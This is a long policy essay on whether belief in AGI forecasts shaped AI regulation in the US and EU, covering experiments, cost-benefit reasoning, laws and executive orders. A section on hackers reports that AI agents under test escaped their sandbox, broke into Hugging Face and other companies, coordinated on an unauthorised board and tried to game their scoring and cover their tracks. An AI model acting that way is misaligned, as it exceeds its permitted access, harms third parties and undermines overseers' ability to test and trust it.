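The best direct evidence on distraction concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *PNAS*) reports three online experiments with 10,800 different people, recruited between February and June 2024. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

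In each study, one group read five headlines and the opening text of their stories, all about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, or how much it would matter. The third study asked all three questions.

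| What people rated, after headlines about existential risk | Change in an earlier study | Change in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, no clear effect |
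| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, no clear effect |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

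One estimate does favour the critics. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter 0.42 points less on a ten-point scale. After correction, the *P* value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The drop did not appear in the larger third study, so it may well have been chance. But the tests differed, since the second study also included Britons and asked each person to rate only one statement of each kind.

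*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the experiments that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Her caution is sensible. People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a legislative committee with 20 hearing days cannot spend 15 on superintelligence and 15 on deepfakes. Budgets are limited in the same way. Legislators also listen to lobbyists, who have many more ways to influence them than showing them five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what they imply for funding, expertise and regulators'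 attention.

The hours spent on superintelligence might also come from subjects other than AI. A committee interested in extinction could hold five more days of hearings on AI and five fewer on farm subsidies. Researchers could test this by counting hearings, staff and grants before and after superintelligence became a popular subject.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into steps. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads to laws about AI that does not exist yet. These effects then distract people from present harms.

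Swoboda and colleagues find weak support for the claim that warnings of extinction drew investment to AI. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Even if the warnings had brought in the money, some of it could have gone towards fixing present problems. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so the group has a stake in the debate. Critics could answer them by showing that the warnings changed what investors or legislators did.

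Warnings of extinction may also influence the public less than either side supposes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that such warnings have not produced lasting public action. People become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A minister who wants public support for an AI inspectorate might therefore do better to explain what the inspectorate would do about those issues.

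### When the possible loss is enormous

A more basic objection to the rule is that a large enough *D* justifies anything. If the loss in the first example were a thousand times as large, the threshold would fall from 10% to 0.01%, so anyone who could imagine a terrible enough disaster could demand almost any sum to prevent it.

*Big bang, low bar* argues for the opposing principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. It answers a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The principle is a reasonable guide to what deserves attention, because a few experts can study an unlikely disaster for very little money, but it gives much less support to expensive action.

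*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they judge safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the American economy produces per person in a year. The paper's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could remove up to half of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year on reducing the risk, even if the government gives no weight to future generations.

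But when Jones ran the same model 10 million times with different assumptions, the best amount to spend was zero in 33% of the runs. That share fell to 15% with some concern for future generations and to 13% with a higher possible risk. Zero was best mostly when the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In the main example, if spending were one-fifth as effective, the best amount would fall from 15.8% of GDP to nothing, although everyone's life would still be at stake.

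A huge *D* justifies spending only if there is also evidence that the spending would reduce the risk. Jones assumes how much it would, rather than measuring it. In the main example, the assumption is that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. If the true figure is far lower, the case for spending is far weaker.

If a policy even slightly raises the chance of disaster, perhaps by speeding up a race with China, then *a* is negative and a larger *D* makes the policy worse. *D* also doesn't help officials choose between measures, because it multiplies the benefit of all of them. They still have to compare how much of the loss each measure would prevent for its cost.

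### Measures that pay if the companies fail

An official who doesn't trust any estimate of *p* can start with robust measures. Let *b* be the ordinary benefit that a measure brings whether or not the companies succeed. The condition, leaving out *H*, is then

*b* + *p* × *a* × *D* > *C*.

If *b* is at least as large as *C*, the official does not need to know *p*. A smaller *b* can still lower the threshold a lot. In the first example, $800 million of ordinary benefits would lower it from 10% to 2%.

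Incident reporting passes this test most easily of the commonly proposed measures. IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. The break-in involved existing models, so this duty would be useful even if AI never improved again. The main danger is defining "incident" so broadly that companies send officials too many trivial reports.

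The case for another bill depends more on *p*. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a company to report when one of its internal models has shown, without prompting, that it can substantially speed up or automate AI research. Those reports would matter much less if automated research turned out to be only a modest improvement, but the requirement would also be less of a burden, because a company whose models made little progress would have little to report.

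**Independent verification of labs** would also be useful if the labs never build an automated researcher, because hospitals and insurers will still want to know whether the safety claims about the products they buy are true. Ball compares it to bank supervision, in which an official can flag a practice that breaks no rule but could get out of hand, called a "matter requiring attention", and later check what the bank has done about it. A small corps of inspectors would probably justify its cost on those grounds, but permanent teams inside every lab would be harder to justify if progress stalled.

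**Security standards** that provide basic protection are worthwhile at any *p*, because models that can find serious software flaws are already worth stealing. IFP wants government agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. It also wants the guidelines tested in a government facility. Protection against a determined foreign intelligence service costs far more and gets in researchers' way. The case for it is stronger if labs automate their research, since IFP expects that to make the weights more valuable to spies.

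Preparation may also prevent a panic. IFP researchers Fist and Khan argue that if serious dangers appear, the public will demand action and politicians without a plan may choose badly. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI. A frightening accident could produce the same pressure even if the companies never reached their goals, so this benefit, too, does not depend entirely on their success.

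### Agreeing in advance when to do more

Officials can decide now which more expensive measures they will take if AI reaches a certain ability. New evidence can change someone's view of a policy, as it did for Ball. He moderately opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier AI, even after amendments that he thought had improved it. About a month after those amendments, OpenAI released an early version of its o1 reasoning model, which persuaded him that at least superhuman mathematics was near. That was one reason he later supported SB 53, a milder bill.

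A legislature can write down in advance what evidence would trigger a measure. Suppose an official thinks the companies have a 5% chance of succeeding, and the measure is justified only if that chance is at least 10%. She picks a test that AI would pass 80% of the time if the companies are going to succeed, but only 10% of the time if they are not. If AI passes, her estimate rises to about 30% and she goes ahead. If it fails, her estimate falls to about 1%. People who disagree about the companies' chances today can agree to this plan, because they only need to agree on what the test would show.

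IFP's conditional plan for slowing down works in much the same way. IFP wants the government's AI testing office to write the guidelines, which would also specify how much human oversight automated research needs. IFP thinks most of their value would come from making officials and companies plan in advance for what to do after a sudden jump in AI ability.

A trigger is useless if it comes too late, so when an institution takes years to build, such as an inspectorate, the government should hire and train the staff now and make only their stronger powers depend on the test. Someone outside the labs should do the measuring, because a company close to a threshold will always have a reason to prefer the lower figure.

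### Measures that depend on the odds

A halt to frontier AI development is the clearest example of a measure that a government should not adopt without an opinion on *p*. Suppose a halt would cost $20 billion in delayed medicines and lost growth but prevent 80% of a $50 billion loss. It would pay only if *p* were above 50%. If the loss were $1 trillion, the threshold would be 2.5%. Two ministers who agree about OpenAI's chances can therefore disagree about a halt because one expects expensive disruption and the other a catastrophe.

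Ball said that a global pause follows naturally from Eliezer Yudkowsky's assumptions, which Ball does not share. A milder version would require governments to track all the world's computing power and license large purchases of it, treating chips rather like uranium. He thought this would greatly increase surveillance and restrict what people could do with computers, harms that a figure for lost growth does not include.

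Rob Wiblin, while interviewing Ball, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at around 10%. He thought a pause might be the only thing worth considering if the chance were 99%, but that at 10% other risks and downsides still mattered. He suggested more research into how models work, more openness from companies and better monitoring of AI systems. Ball agreed that these would be useful in many futures.

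A ban on superintelligence alone would probably stop some ordinary research too, because a regulator would have to stop the work some way short of superintelligence. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible therefore has a reason to care about the ban, though it would forbid something they believe can't happen.

A halt also needs the companies to trust one another. Clark's *Import AI 468* describes a mathematical model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two firms race to develop a dangerous technology. If the firms trust each other very little, they race until a disaster happens. If they trust each other somewhat, better monitoring can at first make an early halt less likely, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. Monitoring that is fast enough solves this problem. A government that paid for only moderately good monitoring might therefore gain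 very little.

The value of technology for checking how others use their AI chips depends on *p* in a similar way, because its main use would be to enforce an agreement that nobody would need if the companies failed. But it is cheap. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on it and that an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. A government could justify that expense even at a very low *p*.

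A large public computing programme is a much bigger gamble. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on chips to avoid depending on the frontier labs. If the labs succeed, having its own supply is worth $20 billion. If they fail, scientists get $4 billion of value from using the chips for work such as weather forecasting and drug research. The programme then pays off only if *p*, the probability that the labs succeed, is above 37.5%. A smaller cluster that universities already needed would be worth buying whatever happened to OpenAI. An unsure government could also start with the site and the power connection, which take a long time to arrange and keep much of their value, and buy the chips later, since they go out of date much faster.

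## How belief and disbelief shaped policy in the United States

American politicians have been hearing about AGI from the frontier labs since at least 2023. Some believed the companies and others did not, but their beliefs don't always explain what they did. For example, a senator who is convinced that superintelligence is near might vote against a ban on state AI laws because it would cancel her own state's law against cloning singers' voices. She would have voted the same way if she had thought superintelligence was impossible.

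Two checks help show whether a belief caused a decision or merely accompanied it. One is whether the law or order contains something that only a believer, or only a sceptic, would have wanted. The other is whether its timing matches a change in opinion about AI or some other event, such as an accident or an approaching election.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Toner and Saunders testified at the last one. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 people, looking for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators shared. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the hearings into themes.

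Three ideas kept coming up: AI will bring tremendous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies promote the country's values by building it. Leach's best evidence concerns the first idea. At the first hearing, Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems could not. Ten weeks later, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

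The evidence that senators got the other two ideas from industry is weaker, because some senators spoke before the industry witnesses did. Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's William Dally, that the AI genie was out of the bottle, with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons likewise worried about AI that reinforced Chinese Communist values, and the head of a deepfake-detection company warned the subcommittee against China's approach about a year later. Senators may have picked up these ideas from industry elsewhere, but the hearings can't establish that.

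Leach also writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point counts ten of 16 who do. The appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of whom worked for technology companies. Three more, Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, are labelled as partly from industry, but all three have publicly criticised it. Stuart Russell, an academic who wanted regulation, made one of the biggest claims about benefits. He told senators that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which Leach calculates is 222 times the value of the US stock market.

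Senator Blumenthal believed the AI companies but still wanted to restrain them. He said in July 2023 that he didn't think a pause was going to happen, and he compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers around. He thought "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away. That September, he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a licence from an independent body. Their proposal counts against Leach's claim that senators didn't consider limits on AI because they believed it was inevitable.

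The proposal never became law. An essay in Time about the last hearing said that Washington had mostly dismissed AGI as marketing or metaphor, and expressed hope that the testimony had changed that. Blumenthal said at the hearing that human-level AI was "very far from science fiction", a view he had held for over a year. Hawley remarked that the witnesses had less of a vested interest than executives in "painting that rosy picture". The two senators leading the inquiry therefore already took the goal seriously, and they still couldn't get a bill through Congress. Their failure counts against the idea that governments fail to prepare mainly because officials don't believe the companies. Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, even though hardly anyone dismisses privacy concerns as speculative.

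President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any model was known to have used at the time. Only someone who expected much more powerful models would have had a reason to write that rule, so belief in rapid progress probably shaped it, though a person can expect rapid progress without believing in AGI.

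Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Three days later, he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Between the two acts, he appeared with Masayoshi Son, who promised that AGI would come very soon. The revocation did not depend on whether Trump believed him, since Republicans had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal the order.

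### The ten-year ban on state laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on AI for ten years. Hanna and Bender wrote two weeks later that promises of AGI "help motivate" the ban, but they did not quote any of its sponsors.

In public, the sponsors of the ban on state AI laws mostly made two other arguments. State legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, and the sponsors said companies could not follow 50 sets of rules. They also said that slowing American companies down would help China. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, compared the ban to the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s. These arguments don't depend on AGI and would also apply to self-driving cars. Promises of AGI may still have helped, because a race with China matters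 more if the winner gets AGI, but the public arguments don't show that those promises were needed.

The companies' promises, taken literally, were a reason to oppose the ban on state AI regulation. The ban would have lasted until 2035, about seven years past OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher. A legislator who believed that date would have expected the ban to stop states from regulating AI during the period when it changed most. The ban makes more sense for someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary, if very useful, technology.

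Some opponents did object to the ban because AI might advance quickly. In the *New York Times* that June, Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt because AI might change the world fundamentally within two years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said she had not known it contained the ban, which she now opposed partly because nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. But Greene was also defending states' rights, and other opponents had more immediate concerns. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect children online and to keep Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians. Attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep enforcing the laws they had.

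On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Blackburn had negotiated a compromise with Cruz but abandoned it the day before the vote, and support for the ban then collapsed. Senators had so many other reasons to oppose the ban that it would probably have failed even if Amodei had never written about it. Forecasts of powerful AI probably strengthened some people's opposition, but there is little sign that they decided the result.

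In December 2025 the Trump administration tried to restrain the states by other means, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by saying that leadership in AI will promote American security and "dominance across many domains". A month earlier he had launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI and government data. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the country as being "in a race for global technology dominance".

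Belief in the companies' goals can lead to less regulation as well as more, because some believers see AI development as a race. Someone who thinks superintelligence could escape human control has a reason to want the labs to slow down, while someone who thinks it will obey whoever builds it first has a reason to want America's labs to speed up, and may see every safety rule as helping China. Neither of Trump's orders requires such a strong belief, though, since an official who expected AI to be about as important as oil would also want the country to dominate it.

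### Risks inside the lab

California passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, three months after the Senate vote, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. Both laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their most powerful models. Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that these assessments must include risks from a developer's "internal use" of its own models, and that both laws mention loss of control.

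Product safety rules usually apply when a company puts something on the market, so a carmaker can keep a very dangerous prototype in its garage. If legislators had thought of AI models only as products, they would have had little reason to ask what a lab did with a model before releasing it. That question becomes important if the lab plans to have AI do most of its research, because a model could then do serious damage, or help build a more dangerous successor, before it had any customers.

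The internal-use provision is the best evidence in either law that the companies' research plans influenced policy, but it isn't conclusive. A lab's own staff could misuse an unreleased model to attack a power grid, so a legislator could want the provision without expecting AI to improve itself. Several labs had already written about internal risks in their voluntary safety policies, and the drafters may have followed them. Ball describes what the laws cover but doesn't say what the legislators believed.

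The legislators were less willing to have anyone check the companies' answers. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required yearly outside audits. Early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act also required audits, but legislators removed the requirement. Ball thought this was probably for the better. He wrote that the drafts were only "thin sketches" that left open who would do the audits, what qualifications the auditors would need, who would assess them and how they would stay financially independent of the labs.

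Ball takes the labs' plans to automate research very seriously, so his approval shows that the removal of audits did not have to come from disbelief, since someone who believes the labs can still oppose a badly designed safeguard. But he also describes a dispute that arose without audits. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model since SB 53's transparency rules took effect. Within a day a campaign group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law and said it could owe millions in fines. OpenAI had to follow its own safety policy, but the policy was ambiguous in places and there was no trusted body to interpret it. Ball declined to take a side because he was advising an organisation that was writing about how the law was working.

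Another gap in California's reporting rules is that a company has to report a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This helps explain why, as IFP later pointed out, the law would not have made OpenAI disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. The legislators had imagined that something could go wrong inside a lab, but the reporting duty covers few incidents less serious than a disaster.

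### Hackers, real and artificial

The Trump administration became more interested in oversight in the spring of 2026, mainly because of concerns about computer security. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that encouraged developers to give the government early access to advanced models. He had postponed the signing by two weeks, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the final version scaled back federal oversight. It reduced the government's access period before a developer shared a model with other trusted partners from up to 90 days in the May draft to up to 30.

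Both versions of the order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The administration seems to have responded to what AI could already do, because officials feared hackers would use it. That fear didn't require them to believe in superintelligence, and their wish to help the industry kept the response small. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), opens with America's lead in AI.

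The next attack came from AI agents themselves. In July, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The agents escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment where they were supposed to work, and reached the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes this as part of an effort by the agents to cheat on the test and cover their tracks.

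METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated and found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and around 700 had taken part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. In its account, published on 26 August, OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said that agents had kept working on apparently impossible tasks and adopted one another's goals. By then the break-in had prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three intrusions it had not noticed, and Meta had disclosed a similar one.

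People who already feared losing control of AI saw the attack as an early example of that. Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic in September, described it as part of the models' general strategy for working out how they would be graded. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, objects to this way of talking, which treats whatever a model does as intentional, and thinks it dominates the industry's rhetoric.

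Describing the agents as rogues may draw attention away from the engineers who reduced the safeguards and left a route to the internet. Slabe wants a new criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent avoidable harm by their AI agents. California sued OpenAI in November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported that month in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A judge can decide that case without taking a view on superintelligence.

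Still, the wider alarm got politicians' attention, which gave critics of hype some of what they wanted even though they thought the alarm was exaggerated. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, calls it "another cycle of hype and mania" that industry leaders have encouraged for years to their own benefit, but grants that this time it got more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. A bipartisan safety bill had appeared in Congress, though it had stalled by September, and states and cities were taking new action.

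It is difficult to say how much of this came from the break-in and how much from talk of extinction, because the two arrived together in September 2026. Coxon's warning and Amodei's call to slow down both cited the break-in. The break-in probably mattered more for the lawsuit, which needed a specific harm. For the bills, both pushed in the same direction, so their effects can't be separated.

### The White House Accord

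On 29 September the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with Trump. They promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so the government can still do more.

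The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a promise that almost certainly came from the events of the summer. They also agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems were working as the designers intended. Both promises concern the AI of 2026 and would make sense even if it never improved.

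Politics probably affected the timing. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and many communities were fighting new data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of people worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump could use the agreement to show voters that he was dealing with the problem while he continued to back building data centres. He also had allies in the industry, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who with his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump.

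An accord driven by belief in superintelligence would probably limit automated AI research, or at least set a trigger for slowing it down. Basu summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*", which is close to the opposite of the slower pace Amodei had asked for 17 days earlier. Amodei signed anyway and called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who had dismissed talk of runaway superintelligence, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Since both men welcomed the accord, it is very weak evidence of whether the government believes the companies' forecasts.

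Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. (The White House now lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in xAI's place.) Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will choose their own auditors, who will start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against.

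The deadlines will make more difference to some companies than to others. Anthropic had let METR work inside the company since August, before anyone signed the accord. If a company with no such arrangement hires a competent auditor by December 31 and gives it real access, the accord will deserve much of the credit. But a company could also meet the deadline by hiring someone just to sign a form, which would make no one safer.

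### What "Super Intelligence" now means

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. A week earlier, he had said at the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first got 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order mentions no other consultation, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

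The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and agencies "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old term, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order gives Super Intelligence the definition that federal law already uses for artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set.

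| Who is using the term | What they mean by it | Does a spam filter count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers, usually | A hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities | No |
| Trump's executive order | Everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence | Yes |
| Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman | A frontier language model at or close to the "high bar of super intelligence" | No |

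Some evidence suggests that the name reflects a real belief. The order says that today's systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and speaks of a new era. On 4 December Trump called the new term "much more accurate" and added that the technology might sometimes be "too super", so that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes both remarks. But a president who literally thought that machines had surpassed the best human minds would surely do more than rename the technology and sign a voluntary pact. The order praises existing products but does not discuss the companies' claim that something far more capable is coming.

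Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, criticised the new term after the UN speech, a day before Trump signed the order. Sinha argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that grand names for computer systems misdirect public concern and "derail legal and policy frameworks". The old name, "artificial intelligence", was partly branding too. John McCarthy chose it in 1955, in a funding proposal for a summer workshop, largely to set the project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the proposal, later called "intelligence" a "suitcase word" because people pack many different abilities into it, such as reasoning, planning and self-awareness.

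Sinha thinks people who fear rogue machine minds and people who expect a utopia have fallen for the same metaphors. Like Hanna and Bender, Sinha stresses that a language model only predicts likely text, but that doesn't settle how capable or dangerous the model is. Hugging Face, for example, had to deal with a real intrusion regardless of what the agents understood.

Sinha is more convincing about law. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Sinha describes AI as a family of technologies that resemble one another but have no single essential feature in common. Legislators can regulate such a family if they say which members they mean. Trump's order makes this harder because it calls the whole family "Super Intelligence", a term that used to mean one hypothetical member. A federal analyst who wants to warn that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 now has to explain that she doesn't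 mean existing AI, such as the software that sorts her email.

Trump's new use of "superintelligence" removes most of the word's meaning. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Under the companies' usual definition, the ban would apply to something that does not exist yet, but under Trump's it would cover chatbots, satnavs and most of the software the government uses. That same season Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also used the word in the narrower sense when he warned that people might not keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than they are.

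The term "Super Intelligence" (SI) has not spread very far. Newsom signed an order of his own a day later to keep California's agencies using "artificial intelligence", and Lieu said that Congress would not adopt SI as a general term. Giella found that federal agencies were using both terms. When the Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

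Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition for Congress. If Kratsios kept the existing definition, Congress would need another word for systems that outperform the best humans. If he wrote one that described such systems, federal law would for the first time have a term for what the companies say they are trying to build, but most of what agencies now call Super Intelligence would no longer qualify.

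## How belief and disbelief shaped policy in Europe, Canada and China

American officials rarely say which company's forecast, if any, influenced a decision. We know in one European case, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, had to disclose where its president got a prediction about AI.

### One sentence in a budget speech

On 20 May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued for a more flexible EU budget. Officials had designed the existing one in 2019 and 2020 and committed 90% of the money in advance. Her first example of what they had failed to foresee was AI. She said people then thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

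That November, 73 scientists from Europe, the UK and North America asked her to withdraw the claim, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). After what they called a lengthy process, they had learned that the Commission based it on statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang. The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) reproduces the opening of their letter, which calls these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The scientists also asked the Commission to examine companies' claims carefully and seek impartial evidence. Within a week, more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed the letter.

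A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, not predicting human-level AI the next year. "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios," the spokesperson said, as quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

The reply is half right. Von der Leyen had said "approach", which is weaker than "reach", and some accounts of the dispute did not distinguish the two. But "we expect this to happen already next year" is a forecast, not one scenario among several. It was also out of place in that speech, since her next sentence said that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. Her argument needed only that uncertainty, and she made the same point about floods and heatwaves without predicting when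 one would happen.

### Was the sourcing sound?

All three executives profit when people expect AI to improve quickly, so the Commission should have looked for evidence from people who don't. The three statements were not independent either, because Huang's company sells chips to the other two executives' companies.

But better sourcing would not necessarily have produced a better forecast. If von der Leyen had relied on the AI researchers who expected famous open problems in mathematics to remain unsolved until about 2054, it seems her forecast would have been much worse, even though the source was much more respectable. The scientists' letter contrasts the executives' claims with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove what AI will do next year.

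Von der Leyen could have said that the heads of the leading companies expected AI to approach human reasoning within a year or two, that many researchers expected it to take decades, and that the EU should not fix its budget around either view. That would have been accurate and would have made a better case for flexibility than the sentence she used.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), which published the letter, found another lapse in checking. It complained to the European Ombudsman that a Commission reply to a request for documents included at least one ChatGPT-generated link, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*.

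### How the forecast looks at the end of 2026

The forecast was for "next year", which is now nearly over. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to grade strictly, but the forecast looks much better now than it did when the scientists objected.

Mathematics is the clearest case. In June 2026 more than 150 professors backed the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments in particular not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities (The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). By October AI had solved hundreds of open problems, which would have badly surprised any science ministry that had taken the warning as a forecast.

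The declaration's supporters also wanted human judgement to guide mathematical research, and some already thought AI was changing the subject profoundly. One supporter, the physicist and former Dutch science minister Robbert Dijkgraaf, called mathematics "one of the disciplines most fundamentally affected" (Leiden University, 2026). Leiden University counted more than 2,300 signatories.

AI was much less impressive at messy work such as running a café. So the forecast was right, and perhaps too cautious, about problems whose answers a computer can check, but it remains unproven for human reasoning in general. Of the two dates in the speech, 2026 now looks much closer to the truth than 2050.

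This doesn't show that the Commission chose its sources well. If it had picked Elon Musk's forecast for 2025, it would have been wrong. An official who repeats whichever executive she heard last will sometimes be right, but she can't tell which of the forecasts she repeats are correct.

### Which policies needed AGI?

A week after the letter came out, two of the people behind it published *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), which gave several examples of how they thought such beliefs were affecting policy. The last column of the table shows whether someone who expected AI to stop improving tomorrow could still support the policy.

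| Policy | What the critics object to | Could it stand without AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Continent plan | It expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" | Mostly |
| "AI first" policy | Organisations should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions | Yes, where existing AI is useful |
| Tripling data-centre capacity in five to seven years | The electricity, the water and the effects on people nearby | In part |
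| GPT@EC, the Commission's own chatbot | About €7 million over three years | Yes |
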